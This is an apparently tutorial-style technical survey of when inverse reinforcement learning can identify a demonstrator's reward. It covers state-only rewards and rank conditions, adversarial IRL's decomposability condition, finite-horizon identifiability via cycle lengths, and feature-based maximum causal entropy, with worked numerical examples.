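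Real data won't agree exactly because of sampling error, so an observer would have to test whether the disagreement is larger than chance would produce. With staying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the two log-odds add up to 0.54 instead of zero. With 100 observed visits to each state, the standard error of this sum would be about 0.33, so the disagreement could plausibly be due to chance. With 1,000 visits to each, the standard error would be about 0.10.

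When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the least-squares solution for $v$. In some sense, this makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For staying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the least-squares solution gives $v(A)-v(B)\approx2.23$. The resulting reward reproduces the policy exactly, and in both states it is 0.27 higher for staying than for switching. A reasonable interpretation is that the agent prefers A and is slightly reluctant to move.

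### When only one state-only reward fits

Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ both solve the equations. Their difference $\kappa=v_1-v_2$ then satisfies $(P_a-P_{a_0})\kappa=0$ for every action $a$, so the expected value of $\kappa$ at the next step does not depend on the agent's action.

Constant functions always have this property. If no others do, then $v$ is unique up to a constant $c$, which only adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to the reward in every state. If some non-constant $\kappa$ also has the property, the observer can add

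$$\Delta(s) = \kappa(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,\kappa(s')$$

to the reward without changing the policy. This change is not a constant. In the state where $\kappa$ is largest, $\Delta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\max\kappa$, and in the state where $\kappa$ is smallest, it is at most $(1-\gamma)\min\kappa$.

When some state-only reward fits, it is therefore unique up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only vectors that every $P_a-P_{a_0}$ sends to zero. Equivalently, the matrix that stacks all these differences must have rank $|S|-1$. In the two-state example, this matrix has rows $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so its rank is $1=|S|-1$.

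This rank condition depends only on the transition probabilities, not on the reward, the temperature or the discount factor (as long as $\gamma>0$), so an observer can check whether an environment satisfies it before collecting any demonstrations. If two actions have nearly the same effects, the condition may hold but the recovered reward may still be very sensitive to errors in the data.

Rolland and colleagues found that the same condition answers a different question. Suppose that the reward may depend on the action, but the observer sees soft-optimal behavior for it under two discount factors, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, in the same environment. A change to the reward is invisible in both policies if it is a shaping term for each discount factor:

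$$w_1-\gamma_1P_aw_1 = w_2-\gamma_2P_aw_2 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Rearranging gives $w_1-w_2=P_a(\gamma_1w_1-\gamma_2w_2)$. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of $\gamma_1w_1-\gamma_2w_2$ at the next step is the same for every action. Under the rank condition, this function must be constant. Then $w_1-w_2$ is also constant, which makes both potentials constant. Therefore, in exactly the environments where assuming a state-only reward would have been enough, an observer who doubts that assumption can use a second discount factor instead.

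### Boltzmann-rational and optimal demonstrators

The same equations serve for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Its log-odds are differences in $Q^*$ divided by $\lambda$, and a state-only reward cancels from these differences:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a_0) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_0)\big)V^*(s').$$

The unknown is now the optimal value $V^*$ instead of the soft value, but the matrices and the left side are unchanged. Some state-only reward fits one model if and only if some state-only reward fits the other, and the rank condition for uniqueness is the same.

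The last step differs for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose reward is $r(s)=V^*(s)-\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')$. For the same policy, the reward inferred under soft-optimality equals the reward inferred under Boltzmann-rationality plus $\lambda\log\max_a\pi(a|s)$, up to a constant. The soft-optimal analysis assigns relatively less reward to states where the agent's choices are more even, because the agent already gets more entropy there. In the two-state example, the most likely action has probability 0.8 in both states, so both analyses give the same reward gap between the states, 2.77.

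An optimal demonstrator in the example would always go to A or stay there, showing only that A has the higher reward. With two states, this is enough to determine the reward up to scale and a constant. With three states that the agent could reach freely, optimal behavior would show which state was best but not how the other two compared. Cao and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which an observer can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant by watching an optimal agent in several suitably chosen environments.

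### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

Interest in state-only rewards grew with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed this classifier-based method, presented in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to find rewards that still work after the dynamics change. Their example of a reward that fails has three states. From the starting state S, action $a$ leads to state A, which has reward 1, and action $b$ leads to state B, which has reward −1. The agent then returns to S. A shaped reward that gives 1 for taking $a$ and −1 for taking $b$ produces the same behavior. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the shaped reward keeps taking $a$ and lands in B every time.

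They proved that if a reward leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics, it must be state-only. Their method builds the classifier's score from two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

In a deterministic environment, the score at the ideal solution equals the demonstrator's advantage, $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. $g$ is then meant to match the reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant.

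This requires a condition on the dynamics that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. If $s_1$ is linked to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, then $s_1$ is also linked to $s_3$. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Fu and colleagues argue that an invisible change to the reward would need a potential with the same value at all states that can follow a given state. Linked states would then have the same potential, so under decomposable dynamics the potential would be constant everywhere.

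### The gap in the argument

The argument works if each action has a single outcome. If outcomes are random, the equations require only that the potential have the same *expected* value under every action, so different successors can have different potentials. Cao and colleagues point out that the definition is imprecise about the role of the agent's choice of action, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. Their example is an environment with only one action, in which every transition is possible. All states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior contains no information about the reward.

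The problem can also arise when the agent does have a choice. Suppose there are three states, and in each of them the agent can either move to state 2 for certain or gamble, which takes it to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. Every state is linked to every other, but the agent can't choose between states 1 and 3, so only their average reward affects its decisions. An observer could raise the reward in state 1 by any amount, lower it in state 3 by the same amount, and predict the same behavior. The stacked matrix has rank 1 rather than the rank 2 needed for identification.

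Cao and colleagues correct the result by adding a condition. Either the transitions must be deterministic, or the actions in each state must have as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. Under this condition, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

Suppose a state has $n$ possible successors and the actions have $n$ linearly independent distributions over them. Requiring $\kappa$ to have the same expected value $c$ under every action then gives $n$ independent equations for the $n$ values of $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=c$ at every successor solves them, so this is the only solution. The links then extend the equality from state to state, as Fu and colleagues intended. In the gambling example, each state has three successors but only two actions. A third action that always led to state 1 would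 make the reward identifiable.

With random transitions, having enough actions in every state is sufficient but not necessary, because one state's equations can supply constraints that another's lack. Fu and colleagues tested their method on environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition matrices, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. If every transition is possible, each state has 16 successors and only 4 actions, far too few for the repaired condition. But the stacked matrix has 48 rows and needs a rank of only 15, which it will almost always have when its entries are random. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant when they restricted it to state-only rewards. Without the restriction, it recovered a shaped advantage function, and under new transition probabilities this reward led to a policy only slightly better than random.

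They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged robot running forward, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy. Training on the state-only reward gave an average score of 130, compared with −59 for copying the original robot's policy and 316 for training on the true reward. The state-only reward transferred, but with a considerable loss. Restricting the reward to the state can also lower performance when the robot and its environment stay the same. On a standard running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward could depend on the action, possibly because a state-only reward cannot penalize effort.

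*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* states the criterion as $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$ for a transition matrix $P$, and uses random matrix theory to examine whether it holds as the number of states grows. This matches the condition of Cao and colleagues when the agent has two actions and one is to stay put, since the transition matrix for staying put is $I$. If no action keeps the agent in place, an observer has to check the differences $P_a-P_{a_0}$ directly.

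### A checkerboard with no way to stay put

Suppose a robot on a checkerboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so each move takes it to a square of the other color. Squares of the same color are linked to one another through the squares of the other color between them, but no white square is linked to a black one. On an 8-by-8 board, the stacked matrix has rank 62 instead of the required 63.

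So the observer can add one number to the reward of every white square and another to the reward of every black square without changing the robot's predicted behavior. The robot will be on white at every second step whatever it does, so it can't seek out or avoid a bonus for white squares. The observer can learn from its behavior how the rewards of squares of the same color compare, but not how the rewards of white squares compare with those of black squares.

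This matters if the robot later gains the ability to stay still. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and the true reward is 1 on one white square, the goal, and 0 elsewhere. A reward that also subtracts 10 on every black square fits the demonstrations equally well. An optimal robot that starts on a white square two steps from the goal should travel there and stay under the true reward. Under the recovered reward, crossing the black square subtracts 9 after discounting and staying at the goal forever adds 8.1, so the robot stays where it started.

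Cao and colleagues give the general form of this failure. Suppose there are two sets of states, $S_0$ and $S_1$, such that the agent is in $S_0$ at one step exactly when it is in $S_1$ at the next. Then the observer can add $c$ to the reward in $S_0$ and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward in $S_1$, because the penalty at the next step, once discounted, cancels the bonus. A state in both sets gets both changes.

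Being able to stay put in a single state can be enough to prevent this. If bumping into a wall left the robot in place on a deterministic board, a square at the edge would have both itself and its neighbors as successors, which would link the two colors. Rolland and colleagues used a 100-cell grid with this rule and some random movement, and found that the rank condition held. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect on a 5-by-5 grid over 15 steps, with a reward that could depend on the action but did not change over time. The reward was identifiable up to a constant when the agent could remain in the same cell, but not when they removed those transitions.

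### Variables the agent cannot influence

The color of the robot's square is an exogenous variable, meaning the agent cannot affect how it changes. Weather, stock prices and customer demand are more typical examples.

Let $y$ be a state variable whose next value depends only on its current value. For any function $\varphi(y)$, the expected value of $\varphi$ at the next step is the same whatever the agent does, so adding $\varphi(y)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(y')|y]$ to the reward keeps it a function of the state alone and does not change the agent's behavior. Every function of $y$ can be written in this form because $I-\gamma P_y$ is invertible, where $P_y$ is the transition matrix of $y$. The observer can therefore add any function of $y$ to the reward without changing the behavior it predicts.

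For example, suppose a person decides each evening whether to spend the next day indoors or outdoors. The weather is sunny or rainy, and each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.75. There are four states, one for each combination of place and weather. The observer can learn how much the person prefers being outdoors to being indoors in sunshine, and likewise in rain. But adding 10 to the reward for every sunny day wouldn't change the predicted choices, so the observer can't learn whether the person likes sunshine. The stacked matrix has rank 2 rather than 3. If each day's weather were independent of the previous day's, the rank would fall to 1, because the person couldn't use today's weather to predict tomorrow's, and the observer could learn only their average preference for being outdoors.

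Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help as long as the variable remains outside its control. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any number of soft-optimal demonstrators, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. In one of their examples, a firm chooses how much to invest, and its state consists of its capital and a random productivity level. With 400 states and two demonstrators facing different amounts of randomness in productivity, identification required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had rank 552.

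Often this ambiguity is harmless. Someone who can't control the weather will make the same plans whether or not the reward includes a bonus for sunshine. In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues verified that every reward that fit both demonstrators also gave the right policy in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. On a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent around, the reward they recovered from four demonstrators was wrong, but it still produced the optimal policy under a new distribution of wind directions. The ambiguity would matter if the agent gained some control over the variable, for instance if the person planning around the weather could move to a sunnier city.

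### Steering a number toward a target

The existence test has an intuitive meaning in the linear-quadratic setting of Cao and colleagues. Write the dynamics as

$$s' = \mu_s s+\mu_a a+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has constant variance, and let $k_1s+k_2$ and $\lambda k_3$ be the mean and variance of the soft-optimal agent's action.

If the reward ignores the action, movement is free. The agent cares only about the expected next state $m=\mu_s s+\mu_a a$, and it should aim for the same $m$ wherever it starts. Since the average of $m$ is $(\mu_s+\mu_ak_1)s+\mu_ak_2$, this requires $k_1=-\mu_s/\mu_a$. When the noise also has a part proportional to $\sigma_s s+\sigma_a a$, the requirement that Cao and colleagues derive amounts to

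$$\mu_a(\mu_s+\mu_ak_1)+\sigma_a(\sigma_s+\sigma_ak_1) = 0,$$

which reduces to the previous one when the noise is constant.

With constant noise, the variance of the actions determines how steeply the reward falls away from the target $m^*=\mu_ak_2$:

$$r(s) = -\frac{(s-m^*)^2}{2\gamma k_3\mu_a^2}+\text{constant}.$$

For instance, let $s'=s+a+\text{noise}$ with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the agent's actions have mean $3-s$ and variance 1. Then the reward is $-(s-3)^2$ plus a constant. An agent that covered only half the distance to 3 at each step would have $k_1=-0.5$ and fail the test. No quadratic state-only reward explains this behavior, but a reward that penalizes large actions could.

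Cao and colleagues state that the state-only reward is unique when it exists. This holds up to a constant if $\mu_a$ is not zero. If the action changed only the size of the noise, the agent could not influence the expected next state, and the observer could generally add any multiple of $s$ to the reward, which is the same kind of ambiguity as with the weather.

### Other restrictions on the reward

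A state-only reward is one case of a reward that lies in a known linear subspace. Shehab and colleagues study the general case over a finite number of steps, where the reward is a linear combination of known features. The remaining ambiguity consists of the reward changes that don't affect behavior and are also linear combinations of those features. The observer can compute these changes with standard linear algebra.

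The same reasoning applies to an infinite horizon. The shaping terms and the state-only rewards each form an $|S|$-dimensional subspace of the $|S||A|$-dimensional space of rewards. Both subspaces always contain the constant rewards, and the rank condition holds exactly when these are their only common elements. If the features cannot represent a constant reward, the additive constant may also be determined.

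In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment. Two demonstrators were then enough to determine the three unknown weights, and therefore the reward, exactly, even though the firm still could not control productivity. The assumption excludes arbitrary functions of productivity from the reward, so they no longer add to the ambiguity.

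In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that may change over time. Over a finite number of steps, the observer can then choose a separate potential for each step, which leaves $|S|$ free numbers per step instead of $|S|$ in total. The paper studies two ways of choosing among the many rewards that fit the observed behavior.

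The first is to look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, extending the current interval for as long as an unchanging reward can explain the policy, and starting a new interval when none can. This finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. It works because the values that follow an interval do not affect whether an unchanging reward can explain the policy within it. If those values change, shaping the reward throughout the interval compensates.

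The other approach assumes that the rewards at all steps are combinations of a few features that the observer does not know. With each step's reward as a column of a matrix, the problem is to find the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. This is hard to solve directly, so the approach minimizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute for rank.

These methods select the simplest reward that fits, with no general guarantee that it is the true one. The rank condition for state-only rewards, by contrast, shows in advance whether only one reward can fit. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all the changes when it had the exact policy. With 200,000 demonstrations it found only about one on average, and it needed 8 million to find all five reliably. When the policy is exact, the true reward is always among the candidates,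 so the algorithm can only err by finding too few changes.

The search for a few features did well in a transfer test. The true reward combined attractions to a home cell and a water cell, with strengths that drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues recovered a reward from the exact policy on an open grid, then computed the policy it would produce on a grid with barriers. They measured how well this policy predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward's policy and −1.324 for an older maximum-entropy method that assumed the reward never changed.

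## Finite horizons with a reward that does not change over time

An agent with a deadline changes its behavior as time runs out. A tenant may repaint the kitchen in the first month of a lease but not in the last week. If the reward stays the same throughout, these changes can only come from having less time left, so an observer can use them to separate immediate reward from future value.

Let the agent make $T$ decisions, at steps $0$ to $T-1$, and then receive a terminal reward $g(s)$ for the state it ends in. A soft-optimal agent now has a separate policy $\pi_t$ and soft value $V_t$ for each step, with $V_T=g$. The recovery formula holds at every step:

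$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_t(a|s)+V_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

A fixed reward has to satisfy all $T$ versions of the formula at once, so the observer cannot choose each $V_t$ freely, as they could if the reward could change from step to step.

Suppose the terminal reward is zero. At the last step the future term disappears, and the log-odds between two actions, times $\lambda$, equal the difference between their immediate rewards, wherever the actions lead. One step earlier, the agent also takes the next state into account. Subtracting the last step's log-odds removes the immediate rewards:

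$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{T-2}(a|s)}{\pi_{T-2}(b|s)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{T-1}(a|s)}{\pi_{T-1}(b|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,b)\big)V_{T-1}(s').$$

In the two-state example, the agent earns 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Decisions left | Chance of switching in state 1 | Chance of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
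| 2 | 0.577 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.793 |
| No deadline | 0.586 | 0.794 |

The last decision shows that both actions earn the same in state 1, and that staying in state 2 earns 1 more than leaving it. With two decisions left, the log-odds of switching out of state 1 are 0.310 instead of 0. This is half the difference between the two states' last-step values, so state 2's value is 0.620 higher. If the observer sets the rewards in state 1 to zero, the last-step values are 0.693 and 1.313, and the formula gives rewards of 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for leaving it. Two decisions starting in state 1 are therefore enough to determine the reward up to a constant. With an infinite horizon, two numbers in the reward would remain undetermined however long the observer watched.

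The observer can also check the assumption of a fixed reward. In state 2, the log-odds of staying rise by 0.310 as well, from 1 to 1.310, because the agent compares the same two destinations from either state. If the two increases differed, no fixed reward would fit.

Almost all of this information comes from the last few decisions, because with three decisions left the agent already behaves much as it would without a deadline. Each episode has only one last decision, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, the observer needs many episodes instead of one long record.

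### What the observer must know about the ending

The argument fails if the terminal reward is unknown. Shaping the reward at every step with any potential $w$, and adding $w(s)$ to the terminal reward, raises every $V_t(s)$ by $w(s)$ without changing the policy at any step, so all the ambiguity of the infinite-horizon problem returns. A similar problem can arise with the algorithm of Shehab and colleagues for rewards that change only occasionally. The algorithm computes the value at the end of each earlier interval from the rewards it has already chosen for later ones. If the last interval is too short to determine its own reward, the value at the end of the interval before it is uncertain, and the reward in that interval can be uncertain too.

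Two decisions determine only the product of the discount factor $\gamma$ and the difference in values. In the two-state example, the log-odds of switching rise again with a third decision, from 0.310 to 0.344, and only $\gamma=1/2$ is consistent with all the probabilities. But this rise increases the probability of switching by less than one percentage point, so measuring it would take a lot of data.

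Economists use a related idea to estimate how much people care about the future. They look for situations in which the future differs but the immediate payoff does not. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) gives the example of American drug insurance. In the data, patients paid 25 percent of additional costs while their yearly spending was between \$275 and \$2,510, and 100 percent between \$2,510 and \$5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching \$2,510, while one who looked ahead would cut back sooner if they were close to that point late in the year. Such comparisons need not give a single discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, which has no deadline, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices.

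### Weak and strong identifiability

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) asked which environments allow an observer to recover a fixed reward from soft-optimal behavior over a finite horizon. They call an environment weakly identifiable if the agent's behavior determines the total discounted reward of every possible trajectory, up to one constant for each starting state. They call it strongly identifiable if behavior determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to a single constant.

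They proved that weak identifiability always holds when the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Adding up the recovery formula along a path shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)+V_0(s_0)-\gamma^T g(s_T).$$

Without a deadline, the observer could use this kind of sum to compare only paths that ended in the same state, because the observer did not know the value of the final state. Here that value is $g(s_T)$, so the only unknown on the right-hand side is $V_0(s_0)$, which is the same for every path from $s_0$.

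Kim and colleagues instead discount the reward but not the entropy, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward divided by $\lambda$. Two such distributions are equal only if the total rewards differ by a constant.

The total reward of each trajectory does not always determine the individual rewards. If every route to work crosses the same bridge exactly once and at the same step, a dislike of the bridge lowers every total equally. To recover the individual rewards from the totals, the observer has to solve a system of linear equations, one for each trajectory. Without discounting, the coefficients in each equation count how often the trajectory contains each state-action pair. For a single starting state, a weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable exactly when the matrix of these counts has rank $|S||A|$.

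### Testing an environment by its cycles

That matrix can have very many rows, so Kim and colleagues looked for a condition on the environment's structure. They represent the environment as a domain graph, with a vertex for each state-action pair and an edge from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ whenever action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$. The graph is coverable if, from some initial vertex, the agent can reach every vertex in the same number of steps.

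If an environment is weakly identifiable and its graph is coverable in $k$ steps, it is strongly identifiable for any horizon of at least $2k+1$ decisions. Many environments have a strongly connected graph, meaning that the agent can get from any vertex to any other. These environments are not strongly identifiable for any horizon unless their graphs are coverable.

A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, which means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If the agent can return to its starting point by cycles of 2 and 3 steps, it can combine them to return in any number of steps from 2 upward. It can then reach any destination in the same total number of steps by choosing how long to circle first. If all cycles have even length, it can reach part of the graph only at even steps and the rest only at odd steps.

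The test is therefore to find the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths. Kim and colleagues use a 1977 algorithm by Denardo whose running time is proportional to the number of edges. To find the divisor without listing the cycles, an observer can label each vertex with its shortest distance $d$ from some starting vertex and compute $d(u)+1-d(v)$ for every edge from $u$ to $v$. The greatest common divisor of these numbers equals that of the cycle lengths.

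This calculation can use the states alone, because every cycle in the domain graph corresponds to a cycle of states with the same length. An example from Cao and colleagues has three states. The agent can go from A to B or C, must go from B to A, and must go from C to B. The distances from A are 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. The two edges out of A give 0, the edge from B to A gives 2 and the edge from C to B gives 1, so the greatest common divisor is 1 and the reward is strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon.

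A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if the agent can stand still in at least one place, because standing still is a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest letting mice stay put in a maze with cheese, scents and traps if a neuroscientist wants to infer what they value from their movements.

### Random transitions and a misleading formula

The result about trajectories does not extend to all random environments. In the counterexample of Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others, whatever action is taken there. Since the agent can't reach this state more often, it maximizes entropy by choosing actions uniformly, just as it would if all states gave the same reward. These two rewards give different totals to trajectories that visit the special state, but the observer can't tell them apart,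 so the environment is not even weakly identifiable.

A widely used formula gives the wrong prediction here. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey introduced it in 2008 as an approximation for random environments, and later work often treated it as exact. It assigns each trajectory a probability

$$p(\tau) \propto P(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With deterministic transitions and no discounting, this formula gives the soft-optimal distribution. With random transitions, it raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. If the counterexample has ten states and $\lambda=1$, the agent is in the special state more than 99.9 percent of the time under the formula, although the transition probabilities allow only 10 percent.

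The error also affects environments where the agent has a real choice. Suppose a safe option pays 2.5, while a gamble pays 4 or nothing with equal probability, and $\lambda=1$. The gamble pays 2 on average, so a soft-optimal agent chooses it 38 percent of the time. The trajectory formula averages the exponentials of the payoffs instead of the payoffs, and predicts 70 percent. An observer who knew the other payoffs and fitted the formula to the agent's choices would infer that winning the gamble pays 2.6 instead of 4.

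Allowing the fitted reward to vary over time removes the mismatch in predictions but doesn't recover the demonstrator's reward. Cao and colleagues show that the formula then reproduces the demonstrator's behavior exactly if the reward at each step is set to the demonstrator's soft advantage, $Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)$, which mixes immediate reward with future value.

### Full access and full action rank

Cao and colleagues extended the results of Kim and colleagues to random transitions and to terminal rewards other than zero, as long as the observer knows them. Their argument begins at the last step, where

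$$r(s,a) = v(s)+\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a|s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g(s'), \qquad v=V_{T-1}.$$

Only the $|S|$ numbers $v(s)$ are unknown. To use this equation in every state, the observer must be able to see the agent make its last decision in each one. Cao and colleagues call this condition full access at horizon $T$. It means that an agent starting from $s_0$ has a positive probability of making its last decision in any given state.

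The earlier decisions provide equations for $v$. The recovery formula holds for every action, including ones the agent seldom takes, so the observer can follow any plan of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ from the start to the deadline. Substituting the last-step expression for $r$ into the formula at each earlier step gives

$$V_0(s_0) = G(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})+\sum_s N_s(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})\,v(s).$$

The observer can compute $G$ from the policy, the transition probabilities and the terminal reward. $N_s$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the plan. The left side is the same for every plan, so comparing two plans gives a linear equation for $v$.

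The environment has full action rank if the visit vectors of the different plans span all $|S|$ dimensions. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer with full access can determine a fixed reward up to a constant if and only if the environment has full action rank. In the counterexample with uniformly random transitions, all plans have the same visit vector, so the observer learns nothing about the reward by comparing them.

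### Seven steps through three states

In the three-state environment, with no discounting, three paths of seven steps show how this works.

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The vectors (3,2,2), (3,3,1) and (4,3,0) are linearly independent. Subtracting the second path's equation from the first gives $v(C)-v(B)$, and subtracting the first from the third gives $v(A)+v(B)-2v(C)$. These two quantities determine all three values up to a constant, and the last-step formula then gives the rewards.

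The figure of seven comes from a general bound proved by Cao and colleagues. Suppose the transitions are deterministic, two cycles through the starting state have lengths $R$ and $R'$ with no common factor, and the agent can reach every state within $d$ steps. Then any horizon of at least $d+RR'$ decisions is enough. Here that bound is $1+2\cdot3=7$. If the agent can stay in its starting state, $d+1$ decisions are enough, as in the two-state example.

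Five decisions are enough in this example, fewer than the bound requires, since paths with visit counts (3,2,0), (2,2,1) and (2,1,2) are possible. Four are not enough, because every four-step path visits A exactly twice, so the agent can't seek out or avoid a bonus there. With discounting, four would be enough, because the second visit to A can come at the third or fourth step, and an earlier bonus counts for more.

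Changing one transition makes the reward unidentifiable at any horizon. If C leads to A instead of B, every cycle has even length, and the agent is in A at every second step whatever it does. As on the checkerboard, the observer can add $c$ to the reward in A and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the rewards in B and C. If the horizon ends in A, nothing cancels the last gain, but every path includes it, so the agent's choices don't change.

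The same failure occurs whenever the agent has to pass through groups of states in a fixed rotation. With a single starting state, adding a separate constant to the rewards in each group doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the agent can't influence when it visits each group.

Cao and colleagues show that the bounds for deterministic environments also hold with random transitions if the agent has enough different actions. As in the analysis of state-only rewards, the actions in every state must have as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. For example, if one action leads to X or Y with equal probability and another always leads to X, then twice the first distribution minus the second is certain arrival in Y. The observer can combine the equations in the same way, as if the agent could choose each next state directly.

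### Answers to the open questions

The two main questions Kim and colleagues left open are when, if ever, random environments are weakly identifiable, and what replaces their condition when the graph is not strongly connected.

The result for random transitions answers part of the first question, because strong identifiability implies weak identifiability. On the second question, Cao and colleagues prove that full access at some horizon is always necessary when there is a single starting state. For example, an agent that leaves its starting state and can never return collects the reward there at most once, so adding a constant to the reward for every action in that state would not affect its choices.

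Having several starting states can make up for the agent's inability to reach every state from any one of them. Suppose the agent starts in X or Y, where it can stay or move to Z, and it remains in Z once it arrives. It can't visit both X and Y in one episode. But episodes that start in X determine the difference between the rewards in X and Z, and episodes that start in Y determine the difference between those in Y and Z. Together they determine the reward up to one additive constant.

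Shehab and colleagues gave a general answer in *Learning True Objectives*. A fixed change $h(s,a)$ to the reward is invisible if potentials $\psi_0,\dots,\psi_{T-1}$ exist, with $\psi_T=0$, such that

$$h(s,a) = \psi_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\psi_{t+1}(s')$$

at every step and in every state the agent can occupy at that step. These are the time-dependent shaping terms that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also derives, with the added requirement that they give the same $h$ at each step. The environment is strongly identifiable exactly when the only solutions for $h$ are constants.

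This is a linear system with $|S||A|+T|S|$ unknowns, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Checking full action rank directly requires considering a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the horizon. The new test also applies to graphs that are not strongly connected.

Weak identifiability is harder to check because it concerns every possible trajectory. Shehab and colleagues first compute the invisible changes, then check one trajectory at a time whether each change adds the same total to all trajectories that share a starting state. This avoids storing a large matrix, but the number of trajectories can still grow exponentially. They also define an intermediate condition, almost-strong identifiability, in which the totals are known up to one constant shared by all starting states.

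The strong test was also tried on a second grid, in addition to the open 5-by-5 grid described earlier. In this one, a wall forced a robot starting in the bottom left corner to travel straight up the left edge before going anywhere else, so the rewards along that edge could change without affecting its behavior.

Prior knowledge about the reward can make it identifiable when the policy alone does not determine it. Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger restaurant and a charging station. In three of the four layouts they tried, the robot's policy then determined the reward exactly. In the fourth, it determined the reward only up to an additive constant, because some weighted sum of the two distances was the same in every cell. This happens, for example, when the two landmarks are in opposite corners.

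### Boltzmann-rational and optimal agents with a deadline

Full access and full action rank also determine a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward up to a constant. Its policy gives the optimal advantage $A^*_t(s,a)$ at each step, and replacing $\lambda\log\pi_t(a|s)$ with this advantage throughout the argument leaves the visit vectors unchanged. In the two-state example, the two random agents make their last decision with identical probabilities because there are no later mistakes to plan for.

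An optimal agent still reveals less, but a deadline can provide some information about the size of rewards. Suppose an agent gets no reward where it is, but can take a one-time penalty to move to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, with no discounting. If it moves when four decisions remain but not when three remain, the penalty must be between 2 and 3. Without a deadline, it would move whatever the penalty, and the observer would learn only that the new place was better.

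## When maximum causal entropy gives unique weights for a linear reward

The recovery formulas so far require the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state. Large environments have too many states for an observer to estimate all these probabilities, so many practical methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. For a driver, the features might be speed, fuel use and distance to the nearest car. The observer then needs to find only the weights $\theta$. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning computes them from how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates.

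### Many policies with the same totals

Let $F(\pi)$ be the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy $\pi$, and let $F_E$ be the demonstrator's totals:

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

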